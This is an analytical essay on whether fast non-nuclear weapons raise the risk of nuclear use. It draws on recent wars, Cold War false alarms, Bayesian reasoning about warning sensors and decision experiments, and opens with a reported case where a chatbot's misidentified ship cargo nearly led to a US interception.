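In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

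The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and called off the interception. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

The analyst saved time by using AI to reach a conclusion and then to write it up. The second use may have done as much harm as the first, because the familiar format made a chatbot's answer look like ordinary intelligence work. Readers would normally assume that someone had already checked the evidence behind such a report.

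Human checking worked, but only at the last moment. A cargo ship moving at 30 km/h needs more than a day to travel 1,000 km, so officials probably had time to examine the evidence before sending aircraft. The US military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. A Pentagon strategy launched in January aims to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models.

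CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately comment. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", but boarding a cargo ship would not necessarily have led to fighting, and nothing in the account suggests that either country's nuclear forces were involved.

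The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when American officials said the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals on board. The accusation angered Beijing, but both governments had time to settle the question before anyone tried to seize the ship.

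## What have these weapons done in recent wars?

Since 2022, Russia has fired hypersonic missiles at Ukrainian cities, Ukraine has attacked Russian nuclear bombers and early-warning radars with drones, and India and Pakistan have hit each other's air bases with missiles. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, but these wars still provide evidence on whether fast non-nuclear weapons are destabilising. They show how well the weapons worked, how fast events moved, and whether governments raised nuclear alerts, made nuclear threats or misread an attack.

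### Hypersonic missiles over Kyiv

General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there was no defence against hypersonic weapons. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) compares expectations like this with what happened when Russia first used four long-range weapons in Ukraine.

The Kinzhal is an air-launched version of the Iskander-M ballistic missile. It flies about 500 km and reaches a speed between Mach 5 and Mach 10. It may not manoeuvre as well as true gliders, so it is debatable whether it belongs with them. Russia first fired it in March 2022 at two supply depots, which slower missiles could also have hit. On 4 May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot one down with an American-made Patriot system, using a type of interceptor that dates from the late 1990s. Twelve days later Ukraine stopped a volley of six Kinzhals.

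Ukraine has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept Kinzhals, so the missiles can be stopped, but not reliably. If Russia fires four at one building and each has a one in four chance of being stopped, at least one will almost certainly get through. Defences with this success rate would give leaders little confidence that they could wait before deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack.

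The evidence on the Tsirkon, an engine-powered hypersonic cruise missile, is weaker. Most reports say Russia first used it against Kyiv in February 2024. Ukrainian media reported that air defences shot down both Tsirkons fired in an attack that March, and by the end of the year Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of those used. These are mostly Ukrainian claims, but they are physically plausible because the missile slows down as it dives through thicker air. A Ukrainian air force spokesperson said this loss of speed makes it vulnerable to the Patriot and the French-Italian SAMP/T system.

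A much cruder weapon had more effect on the fighting. The UMPK is a kit that adds wings and satellite guidance to an old unguided bomb, so that an aircraft can release it about 70 km from the target. These bombs are small, slow and engineless, which makes them hard to detect, and Ukraine has had little success in stopping them. Tracy cites assessments that they were a major reason for Russian advances, although some analysts had first taken the kit as a sign that Russia was running out of better weapons. Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025.

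### Does a weapon seem less alarming once someone has used it?

Tracy calls the change in attitudes "normalization through use". Before a weapon's first use, people have little evidence to check their predictions against, so they tend to expect either a revolution or nothing much. Its performance in battle then surprises them, and they start to describe it as another weapon of a familiar kind. President Biden called the Kinzhal "consequential" but said it had the same warhead as any other missile. Opinions of the glide bomb moved the other way, from dismissal to respect. Tracy's older example is from the First World War, when soldiers who had expected gas to be a weapon without a defence came to regard it as comparable to high explosive.

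In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype*, Tracy gives two reasons why the early predictions are so often extreme. People give too much weight to the most dramatic past cases. They also gain from predicting dramatic change, because it attracts money and attention. By the time a war proves them wrong, they have moved on to another technology.

If Tracy is right, using a new weapon should make later escalation less likely, because its owner becomes less overconfident and its rivals less anxious. That would limit Johnson's argument that a state's belief in a threat is destabilising even if the weapon doesn't work, since experience can correct mistaken beliefs.

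It is less clear how far this applies to nuclear forces. Tracy's evidence consists largely of statements by Western officials and analysts about the war in Ukraine. An American general's view that the Kinzhal will not decide that war does not show how a Chinese commander would react to a glider approaching a missile base. NATO governments also had a motive to play down Russian weapons in public. The correction was also slow, with fourteen months between the first Kinzhal strike and the first interception, whereas a nuclear crisis might last a few days.

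Some weapons are never tested in war. Tracy explains in the interview that American engineers in the 1960s designed decoys for the Poseidon submarine missile assuming that Soviet missile defences resembled American ones. A Moscow parade in 1964 revealed a different system, which would intercept warheads outside the atmosphere with large nuclear explosions. The decoys were too small for Soviet radars to notice and too close together to survive a blast. Drones that hunt missile submarines could also remain untested, so fear of them might last much longer than fear of the Kinzhal.

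### Three Oreshnik launches

The Oreshnik is a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. According to CSIS's *Oreshnik*, US estimates of its range run from 3,500 to 5,470 km, enough to reach most European capitals from Russia. It releases six warheads, each of which can split into six smaller ones. Putin calls it hypersonic, which is true of any ballistic missile with that range, but there is no public evidence that it carries a glider.

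| Date | Place hit | Rest of the attack | Notice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Dnipro | No large barrage | Confirmed by both governments |
| 9 January 2026 | Lviv region | 242 drones, 35 other missiles | Analysts differed |
| 24 May 2026 | Bila Tserkva | 600 drones, about 90 missiles in all | Reported by the press |

The first launch carried the greatest risk of a misunderstanding. Russia had adopted a new nuclear doctrine that week, nobody had used this missile in war before, and Ukrainian officials at first took it for an intercontinental missile. But the Pentagon said the same day that Russia had notified the United States "briefly before the launch" through the channel the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risks. It also said it had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own.

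The Pentagon would not say how long "briefly" was. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the notice went out automatically 30 minutes before launch, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. The flight to Dnipro, about 800 km away, reportedly took 15 minutes, probably because the missile flew a high arc. If both figures are right, Moscow's choice to give notice left Washington about 45 minutes before impact, well over the 26 minutes of warning in Blair's timeline of a nuclear alert.

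Peskov added that Russia had no duty to send the notice because its agreements with the United States do not cover missiles of this range. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Russia followed a 1988 agreement that requires at least 24 hours' notice. Podvig also thought Russia had notified Washington before the January launch, while the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich said this was unclear, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Russia fires Oreshnik cruise missiles at Kyiv* (2026) reported that Russia had given notice of the May launch, but the article miscounts the launches. Volodymyr Zelensky warned Ukrainians hours before the May launch that an Oreshnik strike was imminent, citing American and European intelligence, according to Michigan Public's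 *Russia pounds Kyiv in powerful drone and missile attack* (2026).

Russia seems to have fired the Oreshnik more to be noticed than to destroy anything. The warheads in the first two attacks were apparently inert, and after the second, Podvig told Dawn that Russia was using the missile "for signaling purposes". Its accuracy is also in doubt. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Oreshnik Misses*, describes a leaked letter from a Russian factory that suggests a guidance fault may send the missile tens of kilometres off course. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian monitoring channel reported in May that a second Oreshnik had come down in Russian-held territory near Donetsk.

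Tracy's study, written when Russia had used the Oreshnik only once, describes a brief alarm followed by reassurance. Western officials soon said the missile would not change the course of the war. The two later launches mostly fit that pattern, since neither set off a nuclear crisis. But Ukraine remains alarmed. Its foreign minister called the January strike a "grave threat" to European security, and by November 2026 Ukraine had run at least three tests of interceptors meant to stop the Oreshnik in near space (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine tests near-space missile defenses to counter Russia’s Oreshnik*, 2026). In September a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee threatened a fourth launch (Mukhina, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, 2026).

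None of the three launches threatened anyone's nuclear forces, because Ukraine has none. They did test whether the United States would mistake a nuclear-capable missile for the start of a nuclear attack, but advance notice and a target outside NATO made that mistake less likely.

### Slow drones against nuclear targets

Ukraine's attacks on Russia came closer to what the theorists fear, although the weapons were much slower. In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two radar sites that help warn Russia of a nuclear missile attack. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea. Images of the second site, Orsk, showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. Orsk is about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory, so a drone flying at 150 km/h would take ten hours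 to reach it.

Ukrainian officials said the radars at Armavir and Orsk were tracking their forces, but American officials disagreed. Acton's calculations in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) mostly support the American view. He finds that Armavir could probably detect some Ukrainian ballistic missiles, but only over a small part of the war zone that included Crimea. Orsk faces away from Ukraine and is too far away to help. Armavir was therefore an entangled target with a modest conventional use, while Orsk had almost no conventional use.

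Russia's official doctrine allowed for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command system, and Russia had just suffered such an attack. Acton thought a nuclear response very unlikely, and expected that if Russia reacted at all, it would raise its alert level or make nuclear threats. Acton saw a larger danger that Moscow would suspect Washington of ordering the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Some Russians did voice that suspicion, including Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, who speculated that the United States had known about the attacks or directed them. Washington told Kyiv that it was concerned. On 3 June a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response", but three days later Acton saw no sign that Russia had responded.

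The radar attacks support the first steps of Acton's entanglement argument but not the last. Non-nuclear weapons damaged a nuclear warning system, and people in Russia suspected the wrong culprit, but Russia did not visibly escalate. Acton thought the strikes had probably weakened the warning system little, because it has some spare capacity, but that Russia might still fear attacks on more of its radars. An attack on several sites at once would have been a harder test of whether Russia would escalate.

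On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. In Operation Spider's Web, small drones launched from inside Russia hit air bases, some of them more than 1,000 miles (1,600 km) from Ukraine. Early accounts of the damage varied widely.

| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | At least 13 |
| US officials | About 20 | 10 or 11 |
| Janes | 14 confirmed, 8 more possible | 12 |

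The Ukrainian figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* and the American ones from bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). The defence intelligence company Janes has the best-documented count because it matched video of the attack to satellite images. It counted seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport aircraft destroyed. Russia no longer makes either type of bomber. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that Russia would need at least seven years to replace its losses, because it builds only one strategic bomber a year.

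Russia acknowledged some damage, announced arrests and called the attacks terrorism. Putin told President Trump by telephone on 4 June that Russia would have to respond. Two days later Russia fired hundreds of conventionally armed drones and missiles at Kyiv and other cities, and presented the barrage as its retaliation.

The attack is the clearest recent proof that cheap, non-nuclear weapons can destroy nuclear forces. The drones gave almost no warning because they were launched close to their targets, not because they flew fast. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest nuclear targets to find, and Russia's deterrent rests mainly on its missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. Moscow lost expensive aircraft but had no reason to think it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

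### Four days between India and Pakistan

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the only one of these cases in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites that it called militant camps, in an attack it said lasted about 25 minutes. Pakistan said it shot down five Indian aircraft, and later raised the number to six. India's most senior military officer, General Anil Chauhan, admitted at the end of May that India had lost aircraft but rejected Pakistan's figure.

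Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan launched 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. Neither count has much independent support.

On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, and commercial satellite images later showed damage at several of them, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases the same day and claimed that a hypersonic missile had destroyed an S-400 air defence battery at one of them. India denied it, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi was soon photographed at that base with an S-400 launcher behind him.

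India's fastest missile in the conflict was probably the BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound, well below hypersonic speed. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and Pakistan had an interest in stressing how reckless India had been. But it is physically possible. A radar at the target can first detect a missile flying at a height of 50 m when it is about 25 km away, and at 0.9 km per second the missile covers that distance in 28 seconds. Aircraft or radars elsewhere might have detected it earlier.

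So Pakistan may have faced the danger described in the argument, with seconds of warning, an unknown type of warhead and a target near its nuclear command. It replied with conventional missiles. Whether it also sent a nuclear signal is disputed. Pakistan's military announced that morning that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, then said no such meeting had taken place or was planned. If the announcement was a deliberate signal, a conventional strike had led Pakistan to invoke its nuclear weapons within hours.

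The fighting stopped that afternoon. President Trump announced a ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked Washington, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged the ceasefire directly by telephone. The disagreement matters because a crisis is safer if the two governments can end it themselves than if an outsider has to step in before more missiles are fired.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile, widely reported to be a BrahMos, which crashed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back. The two countries were at peace then, and Pakistan was not expecting an attack. The same accident on the night of 9 May 2025 would have been much more dangerous.

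### What a few quiet outcomes can show

Most of these wars were unlikely to lead to nuclear use even if the argument is correct. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia never came close to losing its ability to retaliate with its own, so Russia did not have to choose between using them and losing them. Iran, where American forces used AI to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, has no nuclear weapons either. India and Pakistan had more to fear from each other, but they stopped fighting after four days. The United States did not fight Russia or China directly in any of these wars, although most of the theory is about such a conflict.

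There have also been too few episodes to measure a rare danger. The three Oreshnik launches, the radar strikes, the bomber strikes and the India–Pakistan conflict make six. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear use, and the risks were independent, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance that all six ended without it. With a 1 per cent risk each, the chance would have been 94 per cent. The absence of nuclear use in these six episodes therefore barely helps to distinguish between the two risks, although the difference matters enormously to the people living with them.

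Smaller reactions are more informative than nuclear use because they should happen more often, but the record is mixed. The Pentagon saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture in November 2024, and Russia answered the attack on its bombers with conventional weapons. Ryabkov's warning, Rogozin's suspicion and Pakistan's disputed meeting are evidence on the other side. Governments also keep some reactions secret, so outsiders may not learn of a raised alert or a misread radar screen until decades later.

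Even a low risk adds up if such attacks become routine. If each episode carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear use over fifty similar episodes would be about 40 per cent.

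## Does less time make nuclear use more likely?

There have been too few wars since 2022 to show whether short warning leads to nuclear use, so the argument that it does has to rely on how warning systems work and how people make decisions in a hurry. Extra minutes matter, first, because officers can use them to check whether an attack is real.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an attack is under way, and a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time reports one. In 100,000 situations like this there would be 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 999 of the 99,900 situations without an attack. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 9 per cent. As a formula:

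*P*(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

A second sensor that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 91 per cent. If the second reports nothing, the chance falls back to 0.1 per cent, because the two opposing readings are equally reliable and cancel out.

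Leaders with no time for the second check have to decide on the basis of a 9 per cent chance that the attack is real. They would also face 999 false alarms, compared with about 10 for leaders who waited.

In Blair's timeline of a nuclear alert, the radars may not confirm the satellite's report until minute 15, and the president must decide by minute 17. Losing five minutes could therefore mean deciding without the second check. The damage from lost time rises sharply when the loss removes a check, rather than growing evenly with each minute.

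How suspicious leaders are beforehand matters as well.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one sensor reports an attack | If the second sensor agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% | 10% |

Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent before any alarm are as sure after one alarm as calmer leaders are after two. If a crisis has made them too suspicious, they will feel they have enough evidence after only half the checking. Yet a second sensor that disagreed would lower their estimate from 92 per cent back to 10.

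Real systems are less reliable than this example suggests, because sensors and the computers behind them can fail together. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the second, an alarm from both would raise the probability that an attack was under way to only about 47 per cent.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

The test scenario loaded by mistake on 9 November 1979 caused a shared failure of this kind. Screens at NORAD (the US–Canadian air defence command), the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Because all the screens had received the same false data, their agreement was not evidence of an attack. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, learned that none had detected a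 missile, and stood down after about six minutes.

In Blair's timeline, nobody briefs the president until minute 9, so six minutes fits before the briefing. If a submarine fired a missile from close to the coast, six minutes would use up most of the warning time.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very bad after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors within about five minutes that it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Petrov later told the BBC that he became certain only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. Sunlight reflected from high clouds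 had registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust.

Petrov in effect assumed from the start that an attack was unlikely and kept to that view, although many people in his position that month might have thought it more likely. He became certain six minutes after the president in Blair's timeline would have had to choose. Even so, the episode does not prove that a more credulous officer would have started a war, because Soviet leaders might have waited for radar confirmation.

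An alarm during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 left less time. Trinkunas and Lin retell Scott Sagan's account of a bear that set off an intruder alert at a base in Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin it triggered the wrong alarm, which announced the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before interceptor aircraft with nuclear weapons took off. Chyba uses the term "normal accidents" for failures in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to step in. More speed makes such failures harder to stop, even if it doesn't cause them.

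### What haste does to judgement

Someone who hears that a sensor is right 99 per cent of the time may conclude that an attack is 99 per cent certain, ignoring how likely an attack was beforehand. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), Rose McDermott, a political psychologist at Brown University, links this mistake to overconfidence. McDermott builds on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which relies on feelings and habit, and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking works well most of the time but handles statistics badly. McDermott argues that people are least likely to think slowly under threat, uncertainty and a deadline, when they most need to.

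Overconfidence is one of four biases that McDermott considers. Another is the illusion of validity, which makes people trust a conclusion because it fits a coherent story. In an experiment by Scott Plous, people rated a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, even though the second includes the first. A missile alarm during a crisis also fits a coherent story, so leaders might trust it too readily. The prominence effect leads people to put protecting their own side above everything else, so a leader might retaliate before thinking through the consequences. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long their own plans will take, probably matters more in decisions to start a war than in a half-hour alert.

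McDermott expects these biases to have the most effect on rulers who answer to few people and surround themselves with loyalists. Nobody near such a ruler may be willing to ask whether the alarm is false.

This is a review essay and reports no new experiment. Its evidence on the effect of deadlines comes from a 1997 paper about teams under time stress. Trinkunas and Lin cite a 2012 review by Don Moore and Elizabeth Tenney for the finding that intense time pressure makes performance worse. Neither work is about nuclear decisions. A hurried president would probably judge less well, but that doesn't show which mistake the president would make. People in a hurry tend to rely on what they know. Petrov relied on his distrust of a new machine, but an officer who had only ever practised retaliation might have relied on that training.

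The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case where misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe. It is also the best-known case of extra time changing a decision. On the first day, most of President Kennedy's advisers leaned towards air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Six days later, Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. He afterwards said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within 24 hours. But the extra time in this case was several days, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of having seven minutes instead of two.

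### Eight minutes as president

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes, is the closest thing to an experiment on those minutes. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed it. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) says they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021. An SGS seminar notice describes the work as one experiment and two "controlled observations", in which researchers watch how people behave in a fixed scenario.

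Participants wear a headset and play the US president, who learns that missiles are on their way. They have a few minutes to decide how to respond before the attack destroys America's silo-based missiles, and advisers offer them three ways to retaliate. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes, and it is unclear what happens next.

Most participants launched. Kütt said in late 2021 that the great majority had picked one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond", according to ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*. Annelise Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, says two-thirds launched, even though participants had heard that the alarm might be false. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but Kütt was speaking while the study was still under way, and they may cover different groups. Outsiders should be able to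 check using the transcripts of the sessions and interviews, which Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited in a public archive and which were due for release in December 2025.

Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide. The interviews support this better than the launch rate does, because a high launch rate alone might mean only that participants believed in retaliation. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and Riles reports that they fell back on official language about protecting military assets instead of thinking first about human survival.

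It also does not show whether the deadline affected the decision to launch. Some of those participants might have launched even after a week of reflection. To test the deadline's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same evidence but different amounts of time, say seven minutes and two hours. If two-thirds of the hurried group and half of the other group launched, the researchers would need about 135 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

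There is better evidence that the list of options affects the choice. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch when the list included declining as an option. A president can always decline, but some people apparently do not think of it unless it is listed.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found a similar effect among 2,957 American adults. They read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was going to win, and chose between fighting on and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Support for a strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save. When participants then saw both strikes together, support for the smaller one rose because it looked better than the larger. The study did not vary how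 long people had to decide. But in Blair's timeline the president hears the options in a briefing of about a minute, which leaves little time to notice that the set of options is influencing the decision.

Experiments with students and volunteers can answer some of these questions. If researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference between the groups shows that the wording or the deadline changed what those people did. If the cause is a common human habit, presidents probably share it to some degree. But these experiments cannot show how likely a president would be to launch. Volunteers know that nobody will die, and most have never run a large organisation, while a president has experience, advisers and perhaps some rehearsal. It isn't clear which of them would be more cautious. Using virtual reality to make the scenario more realistic may not resolve this uncertainty. *Using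 Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* cites one study in which people made similar choices about a moral dilemma in virtual reality and on paper, and another in which their choices differed between desktop graphics and paper.

*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 256 articles published since the Cold War and found mostly scattered studies that do not yet form a coherent field. It repeats an old call for representative samples instead of samples chosen for convenience. That is good advice for studying public opinion, but even a perfect sample of Americans would represent the wrong people for studying launch decisions, because only a handful of leaders in the world can order a nuclear strike.

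### The slower path through peacetime plans

Short warning times can also raise the risk long before any alarm, by changing how governments prepare. Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a country's leaders once in 20 years on average. If they plan to wait until warheads land, the alarm does no harm. If they plan to launch on warning and would act on one such alarm in ten, the risk of a mistaken nuclear attack is about 0.5 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over 30 years. In return for this added risk, planning to launch on warning might discourage a deliberate attack, because the enemy could not count on destroying the missiles in their silos.

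Writers on this subject often list such changes without saying which have happened. The table separates them.

| Change | Status | Link with fast non-nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| US commanders receive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, late 1950s | Documented | None: Washington feared a sudden Soviet nuclear attack |
| US war plans gain an option to launch on warning, 1970s and 1980s | Documented | None: Soviet nuclear missiles threatened the silos |
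| North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command, 2022 | Documented | Probable: South Korea plans conventional strikes on the North's leaders |
| Russian doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data of a mass launch of aircraft, drones, cruise missiles or hypersonic weapons that cross its border, 2024 | Documented | Stated in the text |
| China adds silos and warheads | Documented | Partial: American precision weapons and missile defence are among the reasons Chinese authors give |
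| China prepares to launch on warning | US government assessment | Partial, for the same reasons |
| Other states adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation because of AI-augmented weapons | Predicted | Not yet observed |

The American cases show that a government afraid of sudden attack will accept dangerous arrangements, and that nuclear missiles were enough to cause this. The North Korean and Russian texts are the best evidence that non-nuclear weapons can have the same effect. But Moscow and Pyongyang both want their enemies to be afraid, and neither text proves that officers have new orders or that a machine can fire anything.

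### Hasn't warning been this short for decades?

Soviet submarines began patrolling off the American coasts in the late 1960s with missiles that could reach Washington in about ten minutes. By Blair's figures, a president would have had no time to save the silo missiles from such an attack, but no nuclear war followed.

Part of the reply is that those missiles were too inaccurate to threaten the silos, so a president could have lost Washington and still had most of the arsenal. The United States also adapted, for instance by keeping a command post in the air day and night from 1961 to 1990. Pre-delegation was another, riskier way of coping with sudden attack. The decades without nuclear war are only partly reassuring, since even with a 0.5 per cent risk each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be about 78 per cent.

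The objection still weakens the case for alarm about hypersonic missiles in particular. American submarine-launched missiles can now destroy silos, so Russia and China already face both short warning and vulnerable silos. A conventional glider that arrived no sooner than these missiles would add to their confusion about what was coming but would barely shorten their warning.

### Speed or vulnerability?

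Many critics of American strategy blame silo missiles more than the weapons that could strike them. Weiner's *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* summarises their long-standing argument that silo missiles are especially dangerous because their vulnerability will lead to launch on warning. Trinkunas and Lin agree that time is short largely because some states rely on missiles in fixed silos.

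An example from Chyba shows how vulnerability can make striking first far more attractive even when missiles fly no faster. In the Cold War, both superpowers began to put several warheads on a single missile. Suppose each side has 100 silo missiles and needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 can destroy only 50 silos. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Chyba adds that putting several warheads on a submarine's missile is less destabilising, because an enemy who can't find the submarine has no reason to strike it first.

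Speed and vulnerability can occur separately, but speed can create vulnerability. If bombers on alert need 12 minutes to take off and get clear of their base, they survive an attack that gives 15 minutes' warning but not one that gives 10. The same is true of a launcher that has to leave its garrison, or a leader who has to reach a shelter.

Vulnerability alone may not be enough to cause nuclear use either. In the cyber wargames, teams who knew only that their command system was vulnerable used no nuclear weapons, but they also had hours to think. A false alarm can still mislead a government with secure forces if it believes it must answer at once. Vulnerability is a better explanation than lack of time for why leaders would want to act early, but lack of time better explains why they might be wrong about the attack. Horowitz's argument about confidence in a second strike is consistent with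 this.

### Politics before technology

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the debate should start with the balance of power. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) argues that new weapons matter mainly because they shift that balance, and that they are most dangerous when they strengthen states that want to overturn the existing order. On this view, the same missile could make war more likely if China or Russia had it and less likely if the United States did. Trinkunas and Lin cite Kroenig as someone who doubts that technology will outweigh politics.

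Politics determines whether there is a crisis at all. In the false-alarm example, it also sets the figure in the first column, which is how likely leaders think an attack is before they receive a warning. Raising that figure from 0.1 to 10 per cent changes leaders' beliefs about as much as a second sensor that confirms the attack. British and French missiles could also reach Washington quickly, but nobody there worries about them.

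But Kroenig's test depends on agreeing which states threaten the existing order, and Ding and Jiang would call the United States the greatest threat. A weapon that reassures Washington may still lead Beijing to launch on warning, which is dangerous for both. Some of the danger also has no political cause, as when a test scenario appeared on NORAD's screens by mistake.

Caitlin Talmadge, now at MIT, gives technology a larger role, but treats it as one cause among several. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) examines how a conventional war with the United States might lead Beijing to use nuclear weapons. American attacks could endanger China's nuclear forces, and the war could convince Chinese leaders that Washington had wider aims. Her argument depends on both. In a 2019 article on the Cold War, *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks*, she argues that technology is often an intermediate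 step between a government's strategy and escalation, because governments that want to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces seek out the technology to do it.

If Talmadge is right, banning one weapon would achieve little while the strategy behind it remained, because planners would turn to another. The weapon can still do harm, though, because a government that wants to destroy another country's mobile launchers is much more frightening to that country if it can find them.

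### Could the same weapons make war less likely?

Trinkunas and Lin are pessimistic overall, but they also give reasons for optimism. Like White, they think precise long-range weapons can give leaders an alternative to nuclear ones. Such weapons may also let a state without nuclear weapons defend itself against one that has them. Ukraine has used drones and missiles to neutralise Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and Trinkunas and Lin suggest that this kind of success could make other countries less interested in acquiring nuclear weapons. Those countries may instead conclude that they need nuclear weapons, because Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory.

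Geist argues that new technology may also favour the side that is hiding. In 2019 protesters in Hong Kong dazzled surveillance cameras with handheld lasers, and Trinkunas and Lin suggest that a state might protect its mobile missiles in a similar way. But an enemy can deceive warning systems too. Chyba reports Lora Saalman's suggestion that worry about such deception helps explain China's interest in quantum encryption, which could make it much harder to slip false messages into a warning network.

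The clearest gains come from better warning. Trinkunas and Lin propose large numbers of small satellites, so that a country would still have warning if it lost a few, and more sensors along poorly covered routes, such as an approach to the United States over the South Pole. In the false-alarm example, a third sensor would help when the first two disagreed. If it reported an attack, the chance of a real attack would be 9 per cent, and if it reported nothing, about one in 100,000. Leaders would benefit as long as the third report arrived before they had to decide.

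## What could give leaders more time?

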